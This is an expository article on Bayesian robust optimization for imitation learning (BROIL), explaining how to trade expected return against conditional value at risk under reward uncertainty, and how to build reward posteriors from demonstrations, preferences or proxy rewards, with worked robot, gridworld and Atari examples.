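# Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning: trading expected return against tail risk when the reward is uncertain

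## The problem: acting well when the reward function is uncertain

Bayesian robust optimization for imitation learning (BROIL) is a method for choosing how an agent should act when a teacher's examples leave its goal partly uncertain. In imitation learning, a person shows a system what to do instead of writing an objective for it. *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Brown, Niekum and Petrik, 2020) introduced the method, which keeps a probability distribution over the reward functions the teacher may have had in mind. It selects the behaviour that maximizes a weighted sum of average performance across that distribution and average performance in the bad tail, meaning the reward functions under which the behaviour does worst. The 2020 solver handles problems with finitely many states and known dynamics. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*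 (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) showed how to pursue the same objective by gradient steps, which extended the method to continuous problems such as robot control.

### Policies, returns and rewards

A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard model of an agent that acts over time. It consists of states, actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, which multiplies a reward $t$ steps in the future by $\gamma^t$. A policy $\pi$ assigns a probability to every action in every state. Its return $\rho(\pi, r)$ is the expected discounted sum of the rewards it collects, which already averages over the randomness in the environment.

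A policy's occupancy $u_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected discounted number of times it takes action $a$ in state $s$. The return is then a weighted sum:

$$\rho(\pi, r) = \sum_{s,a} u_\pi(s,a)\, r(s,a).$$

A policy's occupancy depends on the policy and the dynamics but not on the reward. Once the occupancy is known, scoring the policy under a thousand reward functions takes a thousand sums and no further planning.

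Most work in this line also takes the reward to be a linear combination of known features, $r(s,a) = w \cdot \phi(s,a)$, as Abbeel and Ng did in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004). Their motivating case was driving, where it is hard to write down exactly how the different desiderata trade off. The features carry the desiderata (speed, say, or distance to other cars) and the weights $w$ carry the trade-off. With a linear reward, the only thing about a policy that matters for its return is its feature counts $\mu_\pi$, the expected discounted sum of each feature along its path, because

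$$\rho(\pi, r) = \mu_\pi \cdot w.$$

Assuming that the reward is linear in the features is not very restrictive. As Brown and colleagues point out, a feature can be an arbitrarily complicated function of the state, and a linear reward with a separate feature for each state-action pair can represent any reward function.

A cleaning robot's reward might depend on two features, the dirt it collects and the steps it takes on a patterned patch of floor. The robot can reach the dirt by crossing the patch or by going around it. Crossing gives feature counts of 10 for dirt and 4 for the pattern. The detour avoids the pattern but reaches the dirt later, so discounting reduces its dirt count to 4. If dirt has weight 1 and the pattern has weight $w$, crossing returns $10 + 4w$ and the detour returns 4, so the better route depends on $w$.

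### Why demonstrations leave the reward open

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour. Ng and Russell, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), characterized the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Choi and Kim, in *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2011), note that this set is infinite even when the learner has the expert's complete policy. Some of these reward functions are degenerate. A constant reward, for example, makes every policy optimal, so it is consistent with any behaviour.

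The ambiguity remains even after discarding the silly candidates. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), describe a small MDP in which the expert's action in one state leads back to that state with probability 0.4 and to two other states with probability 0.3 each. A high reward at any one of the three would explain the choice. They conclude that IRL should output a probability distribution over reward functions rather than a single one.

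Real demonstrations make the problem harder because they cover only some of the situations the agent will meet. Brown and colleagues give the example of a vacuuming robot that encounters a floor pattern it has never seen. Suppose the owner guided the robot only through rooms with plain floors. The robot can learn from those demonstrations that dirt is worth collecting, but it can't learn anything about $w$, because no path it could have taken through those rooms had a pattern on it. The pattern might be a harmless rug or a half-finished mosaic, and the reward functions for these two possibilities fit the demonstrations equally well.

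The same gap exists when a person writes the reward by hand. In the running example of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), an engineer designs a reward for a robot that she expects to drive over grass and dirt, but the deployed robot encounters lava. A reward that penalizes lava and one that ignores it would have produced identical behaviour in every environment she considered, so the reward she wrote is no evidence for either.

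A Bayesian learner assigns a probability to each candidate reward function, here called a reward hypothesis, and updates those probabilities using the demonstrations. The result is the reward posterior. Computing it is a separate problem from choosing which policy the agent should follow once the posterior is known. The right policy plausibly depends on the stakes. Brown and colleagues compare the vacuuming robot with an autonomous car that detects a novel object in the road. The car should treat the object as a hazard, while the robot can risk being wrong about the floor.

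### Planning for the average and planning for the worst

The simplest policy choice is the one with the highest expected return over the posterior. Ramachandran and Amir proved that finding it requires no new machinery. For a fixed policy the return is linear in the reward, so

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_\pi \cdot w] = \mu_\pi \cdot \mathbb{E}[w],$$

and the policy that does best on average is simply the optimal policy for the average reward. Their theorem adds that this policy also minimizes expected policy loss, the gap between what it earns and what the best policy for the true reward would have earned. One ordinary MDP, solved once, settles the matter.

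The same derivation shows that two posteriors with the same mean lead to the same policy, however different their spread. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out this weakness in their own robot, since maximizing expected reward discards the uncertainty estimated in the inference step. In the cleaning example, suppose the pattern is harmless ($w = 0$) with probability 0.95 and a fragile mosaic ($w = -15$) with probability 0.05. The mean weight is −0.75, so crossing has an expected return of 7, compared with 4 for the detour. The robot therefore crosses, even though the return is −50 in one household out of twenty.

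Choi and Kim objected to the mean reward for a different reason. In their example, a chain of five states has most of the reward at the right-hand end, and the demonstrations show the correct action, heading right, in every state. The optimal policy for the posterior mean reward still took the wrong action in the leftmost state, and in two states when the prior was uniform. The mean includes infinitely many reward functions that contradict the observed behaviour, and these can pull it outside the set of reward functions that fit the demonstrations. Choi and Kim recommend using the single most probable reward function instead (the maximum a posteriori, or MAP, estimate), which recovered the right policy in their chain. The MAP estimate is a real improvement for fitting the demonstrations, but if anything it handles risk worse, because the most probable value of $w$ in the cleaning example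 is 0, so a MAP planner counts on a return of 10 and gives the mosaic no weight.

Worst-case planning chooses the policy whose lowest return over the candidate rewards is as high as possible. Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, applied this idea to performance relative to the expert. They assume that the true reward is a weighted average of known basis rewards, and they maximize the policy's smallest advantage over the expert across those basis rewards. Copying the expert always gives an advantage of zero, so the optimum cannot be negative, and the learned policy is guaranteed to perform at least as well as the expert, up to estimation error.

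Huang, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Learning safe policies with expert guidance*, use absolute return instead, and consider every reward function under which the expert is within a tolerance $\epsilon$ of optimal. In their example, the expert takes the top of two routes, which earns 100 under one reward function and 70 under another, while the bottom route earns 90 under both. With a tolerance of 25, both reward functions are consistent with the expert's choice. Worst-case planning picks the bottom route, giving up 10 under the first reward function to gain 20 under the second. A criterion that requires the agent to do at least as well as the expert under each reward function would pick the top route.

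That trade looks sensible, and Huang and colleagues stress that the approach also needs no probability distribution over rewards, so there is no prior to get wrong. Its weakness is that it therefore ignores how likely each reward is. Suppose the pattern is only a little awkward to clean, with $w = -1.75$ in the unlucky 5% of cases. Crossing now returns 10 in 95% of cases and 3 in the rest, an average of 9.65. The worst-case planner still takes the detour, because 4 is more than 3, and would do so even if the unlucky case had a probability of one in a million.

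Brown and Niekum (2017) encountered the same difficulty in *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* when they tried to bound how much worse than optimal a given policy might be. The worst-case bound puts all the reward weight on the feature on which the policy and the demonstrator differ most. Such a reward function may be extremely unlikely given the demonstrations, and the resulting bounds were often too loose to be useful.

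Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do have a posterior, but they use it only to sample candidate reward functions, and then plan for the worst one. This kept their simulated robot off lava that the designer had forgotten to penalize. They acknowledge that a robot that plans this way avoids unfamiliar things in general, including, in their example, a giant pot of gold.

### Value at risk and conditional value at risk

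One option between the average and the worst case is to look at a bad tail of chosen size. A fixed policy has one return under each reward hypothesis, so the posterior over reward functions gives the policy a distribution of returns. We call this random return $X$.

The value at risk at tail level $\alpha$, written $\text{VaR}_\alpha$, is the performance level that $X$ reaches or exceeds with probability $\alpha$:

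$$\text{VaR}_\alpha[X] = \sup\{x : P(X \ge x) \ge \alpha\}.$$

The conditional value at risk, $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average of $X$ over the worst $1-\alpha$ of probability mass. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it is the average return over the worst 5%. Many texts define both measures for losses; *Bayesian Optimization of CVaR with Unknown Hyperparameters* (2026), for instance, minimizes CVaR. For returns, the aim is to maximize it.

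Suppose a policy has ten equally likely returns, of which the lowest three are −20, −4 and 1, and let $\alpha = 0.8$. Eight of the ten returns are 1 or more, so the value at risk is 1. The conditional value at risk is the average of the worst 20% of returns, −20 and −4, which is −12.

A tempting shortcut is to average every outcome at or below the value at risk, $\mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le \text{VaR}_\alpha]$. For continuous distributions this is correct. Here it sweeps in the third outcome as well, covers 30% of the mass instead of 20%, and gives about −7.7. The discrepancy matters in practice because a reward posterior usually arrives as a finite list of samples. Brown and colleagues and Javed and colleagues therefore both use a formula due to Rockafellar and Uryasev (2000) that is valid for finite lists and continuous distributions alike:

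$$\max_{\sigma} \left\{ \sigma - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(\sigma - X)_+]}{1-\alpha} \right\} = \text{CVaR}_\alpha[X],$$

where $(y)_+$ equals $y$ if $y$ is positive and 0 otherwise. The quantity $(\sigma - X)_+$ is the amount by which the return falls short of a threshold $\sigma$. In the example, set $\sigma = 1$. The shortfalls are 21 and 5 for the two worst returns and 0 for the other eight, so the expected shortfall is 2.6. Dividing by 0.2 is the same as multiplying by 5, and $1 - 5 \times 2.6 = -12$.

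Javed and colleagues show where the formula comes from. For a continuous distribution with $\sigma$ equal to the value at risk, the mean return below the threshold is the threshold minus the mean shortfall below it:

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid X \le \sigma] = \sigma - \frac{\mathbb{E}[(\sigma - X)_+]}{P(X \le \sigma)},$$

and the denominator is exactly $1-\alpha$. The maximization then finds the right threshold by itself. Raising $\sigma$ slightly adds that amount to the first term and subtracts the same amount multiplied by $P(X \le \sigma)/(1-\alpha)$ through the second. The move pays as long as less than $1-\alpha$ of the probability lies below $\sigma$, and it costs once more than that does. In the ten-return example exactly 20% of the mass lies below every threshold between −4 and 1, so the expression sits at −12 along that whole stretch.

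Value at risk is a simpler quantity than conditional value at risk, but it is much harder to optimize. Brown and Niekum had already used it to evaluate a given policy. They sampled reward functions from a posterior, computed the policy's loss under each, and used these losses to compute a high-confidence bound on the quantile. Brown and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Delage and Mannor that finding the policy with the best value at risk is NP-hard in MDPs with uncertain rewards, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in polynomial time. Conditional value at risk avoids this difficulty because the expression inside the Rockafellar–Uryasev maximum is concave in the threshold and the returns together, and returns are linear in the occupancy, so any local optimum in a search over occupancies is also a global one.

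Value at risk also does not measure how bad the tail is. If the −20 in the example becomes −2,000, the value at risk is still 1, but the conditional value at risk (CVaR) drops to −1,002. The size of the disaster surely matters for an agent that may be wrong about what its teacher wants. CVaR is never above value at risk, so a policy with a high CVaR has a value at risk at least that high.

In the cleaning robot example, the tail average reflects how bad the unlucky cases are. At $\alpha = 0.8$, the worst 20% of the probability mass consists of the 5% of cases that are unlucky and another 15% that are harmless. Crossing has a CVaR of $(0.05 \times (-50) + 0.15 \times 10)/0.2 = -5$ with the fragile mosaic and 8.25 with the merely awkward pattern.

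| Criterion | Crossing, fragile mosaic | Crossing, awkward pattern | Detour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return under the most probable reward | 10 | 10 | 4 |
| Expected return | 7 | 9.65 | 4 |
| Worst return | −50 | 3 | 4 |
| CVaR at α = 0.8 | −5 | 8.25 | 4 |

An agent that maximizes expected return, or return under the most probable reward, crosses in both situations, while one that maximizes the worst return takes the detour in both. Only an agent that maximizes the tail average takes the detour when caution justifies the lower expected return and crosses when it doesn't.

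### The objective

BROIL does not maximize CVaR alone. Brown and colleagues argue that attending only to unlikely bad events can produce absurd caution even in dangerous settings, and they mention a self-driving car that decides never to merge onto a busy highway. Their objective blends the tail with the mean:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \lambda\, \mathbb{E}[\psi(\pi, R)] + (1-\lambda)\, \text{CVaR}_\alpha[\psi(\pi, R)].$$

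Here $R$ is the unknown reward function, drawn from the posterior (or from a prior, if there are no demonstrations). The performance measure $\psi$ is either the policy's return or its margin over the demonstrator, and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on expected performance. If $\psi$ is the return and the fragile mosaic is on the floor, crossing scores $7\lambda - 5(1-\lambda) = 12\lambda - 5$, and the detour scores 4 for any $\lambda$. The robot therefore crosses only if $\lambda$ exceeds 0.75.

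Both older answers are special cases of this family. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives Ramachandran and Amir's policy for the mean reward. Setting $\lambda = 0$ and moving $\alpha$ close enough to 1 reduces the tail to the single worst sample, which is how Hadfield-Menell and colleagues plan when they take the minimum over whole trajectories. The settings in between are new to imitation learning, and Brown and colleagues present their method as the first to optimize such a balance directly under an uncertain reward.

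The objective also depends on the posterior probabilities, which Huang and colleagues avoid relying on by planning for the worst case. In the cleaning example, if the posterior puts 0.1% on the mosaic when 5% would be right, the tail average barely reflects the danger. If the true reward is not among the hypotheses, no choice of $\lambda$ can add it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise do not expect their own inference to work unless the prior gives weight to something close to the true reward. This is a reasonable argument for worst-case planning, because a method that uses probabilities may not be cautious enough when they are wrong.

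### Risk from ignorance and risk from chance

The risk in this problem is epistemic, meaning that it comes from not knowing the true reward function. Other work on imitation learning, some of which also uses CVaR, addresses aleatoric risk, which comes from chance events in the environment, such as a wheel slipping or another driver braking. More demonstrations could remove epistemic risk but not aleatoric risk.

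BROIL addresses only epistemic risk. It first averages returns over the environment's randomness, then measures tail risk across reward hypotheses. Suppose a policy earns 100 half the time and −80 the other half, by luck, under every reward hypothesis. Its expected return is 10 under each hypothesis, so its CVaR is also 10. BROIL therefore ranks it level with a policy that always earns 10, and someone who wants to avoid the −80 outcome needs a different method.

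Majumdar and colleagues (2017), Lacotte and colleagues, and Santara and colleagues all address the risk created by random transitions. According to Javed and colleagues, these methods assume a risk-averse expert and train a policy to match the expert's attitude to that risk. Javed and colleagues see no clear way to extend such methods to a distribution of reward hypotheses. BROIL also takes its risk tolerance from the user instead of trying to match the demonstrator's, so the learned policy can in principle be safer than the demonstrations.

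An agent that guards against chance can still be unsafe because of what it doesn't know. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) reports a gridworld experiment in which an agent plans from a fixed dataset. The ordinary cells are well sampled, but a hazardous cell on the short route appears only a few times. One version of the agent applies CVaR to a single estimated model of the world, and another applies it to a credal set, which contains the probability distributions that remain plausible given the data. The single-model agent was unsafe while the hazard was under-observed, despite its risk-averse objective, because its estimated model did not include the danger. The agent with the credal set stayed safe throughout. The unknown in this experiment is a crash probability, but a planner that commits to one reward function when the teacher's intention is uncertain fails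 in the same way.

One can also guard against both kinds of risk together. *Online Bayesian Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies CVaR to a posterior over environment parameters, and *Bayesian Risk-Sensitive Policy Optimization For MDPs With General Loss Functions* (2025) develops a policy-gradient method that covers both uncertainty about the model and randomness within it. BROIL's narrower scope keeps the problem tractable. Because the dynamics are fixed, a policy's occupancy does not depend on the reward hypothesis, so the planner can evaluate a policy under the whole posterior from one set of feature counts.

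## Building the distribution over reward functions

BROIL and its policy-gradient version, PG-BROIL, both take as input a finite list of reward hypotheses $r_1, \dots, r_N$ and a probability $p_i$ for each. Neither algorithm adds hypotheses or revises the probabilities while it searches for a policy, so any mistakes in the input carry over into the policy. A person can write the list by hand, or a program can infer it from demonstrations, preferences between recorded trajectories, or a reward function that a designer wrote for other environments.

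### Writing the distribution by hand

Brown and colleagues set a prior by hand for a factory that must decide when to replace machine parts. The cost of leaving a machine alone follows a gamma distribution, with a low mean and a tail that grows as the machine ages. The cost of replacing a part follows a normal distribution. They then draw 2,000 reward functions from these priors.

Javed and colleagues write much shorter lists. In one of their tasks, a simulated robot can cross gray terrain of unknown value, which is worth +50 with probability 0.4, +40 with probability 0.3, nothing with probability 0.2, and −40 or −500 with probability 0.05 each. The mean is +5, so crossing looks slightly attractive on average. But moving one percentage point of probability from +50 to −500 lowers the mean to −0.5, and few people could confidently say whether a rare hazard has a probability of 5% or 6%.

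A hand-set prior avoids slow inference. A NeurIPS reviewer of Brown and colleagues' paper pointed out that they could therefore have tested their planner on much larger problems. Brown and colleagues also mention that an agent could learn its prior from earlier tasks of the same kind, but they do not try this.

### Inferring it from demonstrations

Bayesian IRL starts from Bayes' rule,

$$P(r \mid D) \propto P(D \mid r)\, P(r),$$

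where $D$ holds the $m$ state-action pairs in the demonstrations, the $t$-th of which is $(s_t, a_t)$. The likelihood $P(D \mid r)$ requires a model of how a teacher with reward function $r$ would behave. Brown and colleagues use the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are exponentially more likely:

$$P(D \mid r) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} \frac{\exp[\beta\, Q^*_r(s_t, a_t)]}{\sum_{a'} \exp[\beta\, Q^*_r(s_t, a')]}.$$

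Here $Q^*_r(s,a)$ is the return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, with $r$ as the reward. The inverse temperature $\beta$ represents confidence in the teacher. When $\beta = 0$, the modeled teacher picks actions at random, so the demonstrations carry no information. When $\beta$ is large, the teacher almost never makes a mistake.

In the cleaning robot example, the inferred probability of a fragile mosaic depends heavily on $\beta$. Suppose the owner leads the robot to the edge of the patterned patch and takes the detour. We treat this as one choice, with the same returns as before ($10 + 4w$ for crossing, 4 for the detour) and a prior probability of 5% on the mosaic. With $\beta = 0.1$, an owner with a harmless pattern would still take the detour 35% of the time, so the probability of a mosaic rises only to 13%. With $\beta = 1$, the same owner would take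 the detour one time in 400, and the probability rises to 96%. A demonstration in rooms with plain floors leaves the probability at 5% for every $\beta$.

Since $\beta$ multiplies the values, doubling every reward has the same effect on the likelihood as doubling $\beta$, so $\beta$ is meaningful only once the rewards have a fixed scale. Brown and colleagues fix the scale by rescaling every weight vector to unit L2 norm (the squares of the weights sum to 1). Rescaling leaves each hypothesis's optimal policy unchanged, but it can change how a risk measure compares hypotheses.

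Bayes' rule gives the posterior only up to a constant, and computing the constant would mean summing over all reward functions. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) sampling avoids this by wandering through the space of weights and comparing two candidates at a time:

1. Start from some weight vector $w$, solve the MDP for it, and multiply its likelihood by its prior probability.
2. Propose a new vector $w'$ by adding Gaussian noise to $w$ and rescaling.
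3. Solve the MDP for $w'$ to obtain $Q^*$, and compute the same product.
4. Move to $w'$ if its product is higher. If it is lower, move with probability equal to the ratio of the new product to the old one, and otherwise stay at $w$.
5. Record the current position and go back to step 2.

The unknown constant cancels in the ratio. In the long run the chain visits each region in proportion to its posterior probability, so the recorded vectors can serve as $N$ hypotheses with probability $1/N$ each.

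Step 3 makes the method slow. The likelihood compares the teacher's action with the alternatives by their long-run value, and that value depends on what the best policy would do next under the proposed reward. A new proposal has a new best policy, so the program has to plan again, even for proposals it rejects.

Brown and colleagues use $\beta = 10$ and proposal noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, tuned so that the chain accepts about 40% of proposals. They discard the first 500 samples, which still reflect the arbitrary starting point, then keep every fifth sample because neighbouring samples resemble each other. Their gridworld experiment uses 2,000 samples. If they count these after thinning, running the chain requires solving the MDP about 10,500 times. That is feasible for a small grid, but solving an Atari game even once means training a reinforcement learning agent for ten hours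 or more, so 10,500 solutions would take about twelve years.

### Inferring it from preferences

The ten-hour figure comes from Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, who remove the inner planning problem by using a different kind of evidence. In their method, Bayesian Reward Extrapolation (Bayesian REX), the input is a set of recorded trajectories and a list of pairs in which the second trajectory $\tau_j$ is better than the first, $\tau_i$. The labels can come from a person, or automatically from watching a learner improve. The likelihood is the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of paired comparisons:

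$$P(\text{preferences} \mid r) = \prod_{(i,j)} \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_j)}}{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)} + e^{\beta r(\tau_j)}},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the sum of the rewards along the trajectory. The formula compares two things that actually happened, so it contains no $Q^*$. The program needs no planner and no further access to the environment. It adds up the rewards that a proposed $w$ gives to each recording and checks the totals against the labels.

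A linear reward makes each check very fast. The total reward of a trajectory is $w \cdot \Phi_\tau$, where $\Phi_\tau$ is the sum of the features along it. Since $\Phi_\tau$ doesn't depend on $w$, the program computes it once per trajectory and stores it. With 12 demonstrations and 64 features, scoring a proposal takes 768 multiplications and a little other arithmetic. Brown, Coleman and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop, using 66 preference labels.

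Bayesian REX, the method in "Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences", computes rewards from the screen images of Atari games, which have no hand-written features. It first trains a neural network on the demonstrations and uses the activations of the next-to-last layer as features. Because there are so few preference labels, training on them alone risks overfitting, so the method adds tasks that need no labels: predicting the action between two frames, predicting the next frame, estimating how far apart two frames are in time, and reconstructing the image. It then freezes every layer except the last and runs MCMC on the last layer's weights.

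Sampling all the weights would in principle give a posterior over neural reward functions, but the features would then change with every proposal, so the program would have to pass every frame of every demonstration through the network again for each of 100,000 samples. Ensembles avoid this by using several separately trained networks in place of the posterior, but they require one training run per hypothesis. BROIL does not require linear rewards. Its exact solver uses only each hypothesis's reward for every state-action pair, and PG-BROIL only has to score recorded trajectories, so a non-linear reward adds computation mostly to the reward inference.

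Freezing the network also has a drawback. The samples differ only in how they weight the learned features, so if the network doesn't encode something that matters to the teacher, all 100,000 samples leave it out.

Whether Bayesian REX outperforms Bayesian IRL depends on the demonstrations. Brown, Coleman and colleagues compared the two on random gridworlds small enough for Bayesian IRL. When the demonstrations were ranked but suboptimal, Bayesian REX was always significantly better, even against a version of Bayesian IRL that could learn from bad demonstrations as well as good ones. With more than five optimal demonstrations and no ranking, Bayesian IRL was clearly better. This makes sense because an optimal action gives information about every alternative the teacher turned down, whereas the comparisons for Bayesian REX had to be created by labelling random behaviour as worse.

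On each of five Atari games, agents that optimized the mean reward under the Bayesian REX posterior had a higher average score than the best demonstration. But scores could depend heavily on which reward from the posterior the agent optimized. In the racing game Enduro, agents scored 488 with the mean reward and 135 with the most probable reward.

PG-BROIL takes its posteriors from Bayesian REX. Javed and colleagues run 20,000 MCMC steps with a proposal step size of 0.5, discard the first 500 and thin the rest to 20 samples. They report in the appendix that the weights have unit L1 norm (the absolute values sum to 1), but in the main text they give unit L2 norm for the robot-arm task. Thinning to 20 samples leaves only one hypothesis in the tail at $\alpha = 0.95$, but it saves computation because PG-BROIL scores every trajectory under every hypothesis at each update.

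### Inferring it from a written reward

In inverse reward design, the evidence is a reward function that a designer has already written. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat this proxy reward as an observation about what she wants, and they assume that she tends to write proxies that lead to good behaviour in the environments she had in mind. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the feature counts that a robot produces when it optimizes the proxy $\tilde w$ in the training environment. Then

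$$P(\tilde w \mid w) = \frac{e^{\beta\, w \cdot \tilde\phi}}{\tilde Z(w)},$$

where $\tilde Z(w)$ adds up the same exponential over every proxy she could have written. The denominator is important because a candidate $w$ that assigns a high reward to everything would otherwise look like an excellent explanation of any proxy. It is also very expensive, because each term in the sum requires planning with a different proxy.

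Hadfield-Menell and colleagues offer two approximations. The first estimates the sum from a random sample of proxies. The second runs the robot on the designer's proxy, treats the resulting behaviour as expert demonstrations, and applies ordinary IRL. In the second, $\beta$ acts as the number of demonstrations, so assuming a more reliable designer has the same effect as adding demonstrations.

The method worked well in their gridworlds when the designer's proxy was a function of raw sensor readings. It did much worse when the designer first trained a classifier on dirt, grass and targets and then wrote the proxy in terms of the classifier's output. A classifier with no category for lava has to assign each lava cell to one of the categories it has, and there is a fair chance it will label at least one lava cell a target.

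Two follow-up papers relax this set-up. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), Ratner, Hadfield-Menell and Dragan let the designer write a separate proxy for each training environment. They assume that the proxies are independent given the true reward, so the likelihoods multiply, and they sample from the combined posterior by MCMC. They then plan for the mean reward, which ignores the posterior's spread. BROIL could replace this planning step and take the spread into account. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) keeps the proxy linear but allows any space of true rewards for which one can state a prior and approximate the posterior. The designer can therefore write a simple proxy while the robot considers more complicated true rewards.

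### When the distribution is wrong

Three of the four NeurIPS reviewers of Brown and colleagues' paper asked about errors in the reward distribution. One called a misspecified prior the key issue. Another asked for theory or experiments showing how the method performs when the distribution is wrong, and a third asked how errors in the MCMC samples affect the policy.

The tail average does give some protection, and it is possible to say exactly how much. Imagine an adversary who may shift the posterior probabilities toward the hypotheses under which a policy does worst. The adversary has to obey one limit: no hypothesis may end up with more than $1/(1-\alpha)$ times its original probability. The lowest expected return the adversary can reach is the CVaR,

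$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha[X] = \min_q \left\{ \sum_i q_i x_i \;:\; 0 \le q_i \le \frac{p_i}{1-\alpha},\; \sum_i q_i = 1 \right\},$$

where $x_i$ is the policy's return under hypothesis $i$. The adversary's best plan is to load the worst hypotheses up to the limit until the probability runs out, and this covers exactly the worst $1-\alpha$ of the original mass.

A planner that maximizes CVaR at $\alpha = 0.95$ guards against posterior probabilities that are too low by a factor of up to 20. If the cleaning robot's posterior gives the mosaic 0.1% instead of 5%, the adversary can raise that to 2% at $\alpha = 0.95$. Crossing then has a CVaR of 8.8, compared with 4 for the detour, so the robot crosses. At $\alpha = 0.99$ the limit is 10%, and the CVaR of crossing falls to 4, the same as the detour. At any higher $\alpha$, the robot goes around. Giving the mean a weight of $\lambda$ reduces the protection,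 because the largest factor becomes $\lambda + (1-\lambda)/(1-\alpha)$, or 10.5 at $\lambda = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.95$.

If the posterior gives the mosaic zero probability, multiplying that probability by 20, or by any other factor, still gives zero. Crossing then has a mean and a CVaR of 10 at every $\alpha$, so no setting of $\lambda$ or $\alpha$ can protect against a true reward function that the distribution leaves out.

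Leaving a reward function off the list does less harm if it lies between the listed ones. Returns are linear in the reward, so if the true reward is a weighted average of the hypotheses, a policy can't do worse under it than under the worst hypothesis on the list. If the list contains $w = 0$ and $w = -15$, a policy's return under $w = -7$ is therefore at least the lower of its returns under those two, but its return under $w = -40$ could be lower than both.

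Sometimes the true reward can't be expressed in the chosen features. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggest encoding their terrain types as red, green and blue colour values. A reward that is linear in those three values probably can't rank the terrains correctly with any choice of weights. If so, even a perfect sampler with unlimited data would produce a posterior containing only wrong reward functions.

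The likelihood can be wrong even when the true reward is among the candidates. The Boltzmann model treats each action as independent evidence. Suppose the owner walks around the patterned patch ten times in a row out of habit. At $\beta = 0.1$, each detour multiplies the odds of a mosaic by 2.8, and after ten the posterior probability of a mosaic is above 99.9%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a corresponding limitation in their own model, which does not account for systematic mistakes by the designer. Here the error makes the robot too careful, but a habit of walking across the patch would make it just as overconfident that there is no mosaic.

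Brown and colleagues address poor priors by pointing to statistical methods that limit the damage, and they note that BROIL can use a posterior from a version of Bayesian IRL that tolerates a few bad demonstrations. Their experiments, however, judge every method by its returns across the same posterior that BROIL optimizes. The reviewer who called misspecification the key issue also praised this design because it avoids picking one arbitrary reward function as the truth. That is a fair point about comparing algorithms, but it means the results could not have revealed a bad posterior. Brown and colleagues acknowledge in their broader impact statement that BROIL "does not guarantee safety", because the policy is robust only with respect to the agent's uncertainty over what it has learned.

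The Atari experiments of Brown, Coleman and colleagues come closest to a test. They compared a Bayesian REX posterior's predictions for several policies with the policies' real game scores. In Breakout, the player has to release a ball and use it to knock out bricks. One policy never releases the ball. Another optimizes the most probable reward (MAP), and A and D are the weakest and strongest of four partly trained agents. The table gives the value at risk at $\alpha = 0.95$.

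| Breakout policy | Real score | Predicted mean | Predicted VaR | Mean after two more rankings | VaR after two more rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| D | 41.2 | 13.9 | 6.2 | 26.3 | 17.1 |
| MAP | 401.0 | 98.2 | −370.2 | 606.8 | 289.1 |
| Never releases the ball | 0.0 | 41.2 | 1.0 | −5.0 | −13.5 |

The first posterior overrated the policy that does nothing and underrated the one with by far the best real score. By predicted mean, the do-nothing policy beats the best of the partly trained agents. Ranking by the tail corrects that comparison, but it still places the do-nothing policy above policy A and puts the best-scoring policy last. A cautious planner using this posterior would have rejected that policy, which scores 401. Brown, Coleman and colleagues suggest that the demonstrations were too weak, because none scored above 32 and so they gave no evidence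 about whether hitting the upper bricks was good. Adding one correctly ranked trajectory from each of the two misjudged policies corrected both estimates, which more caution would not have done.

Tail risk did reveal a similar failure in another game, Beam Rider. A policy that took no action survived for almost 100,000 steps and had the highest predicted mean, 102.5, but its value at risk was −1,557 because enough of the reward functions in the posterior assigned low returns to inaction.

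### Sampling error and checks

The planner uses a finite sample from the posterior, so it can miss unlikely reward functions even when the posterior is correct. If the mosaic has a posterior probability of 5%, a list of 20 independent samples will omit it 36% of the time, and the planner then assigns it zero probability. MCMC samples are not independent, so a chain that stays too long in one region can miss much more of the posterior.

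Hadfield-Menell and colleagues saw what looks like this effect in their planner. Taking the worst sampled reward separately at each step was substantially more robust than taking the worst one for a whole trajectory. They reason that the whole-trajectory version works only if a single sample is pessimistic about every kind of terrain, whereas the step-by-step version can combine the pessimism of several samples. BROIL evaluates a whole policy under one hypothesis at a time, so it probably has the same weakness.

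A second example is the robot-arm experiment of Javed and colleagues, where the reward has two features, one for reaching the target and one for entering an uncertain region. The arm never enters the region in the demonstrations, so the region's posterior weight ranged from about −1 to +1. Yet the mean reward gave the region a positive weight, and an agent that optimized the mean often went in. The average of 20 values drawn uniformly from that range typically falls about 0.13 above or below zero, so the positive weight that led the agent in could be pure sampling noise.

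This suggests comparing each weight's spread in the posterior with its spread in the prior before planning. If the two match, the data did not constrain that weight, and the agent's behaviour around the corresponding feature will depend on the prior and the risk settings. The remedy is either to collect another demonstration or preference that involves the feature, or to choose the prior for its weight deliberately.

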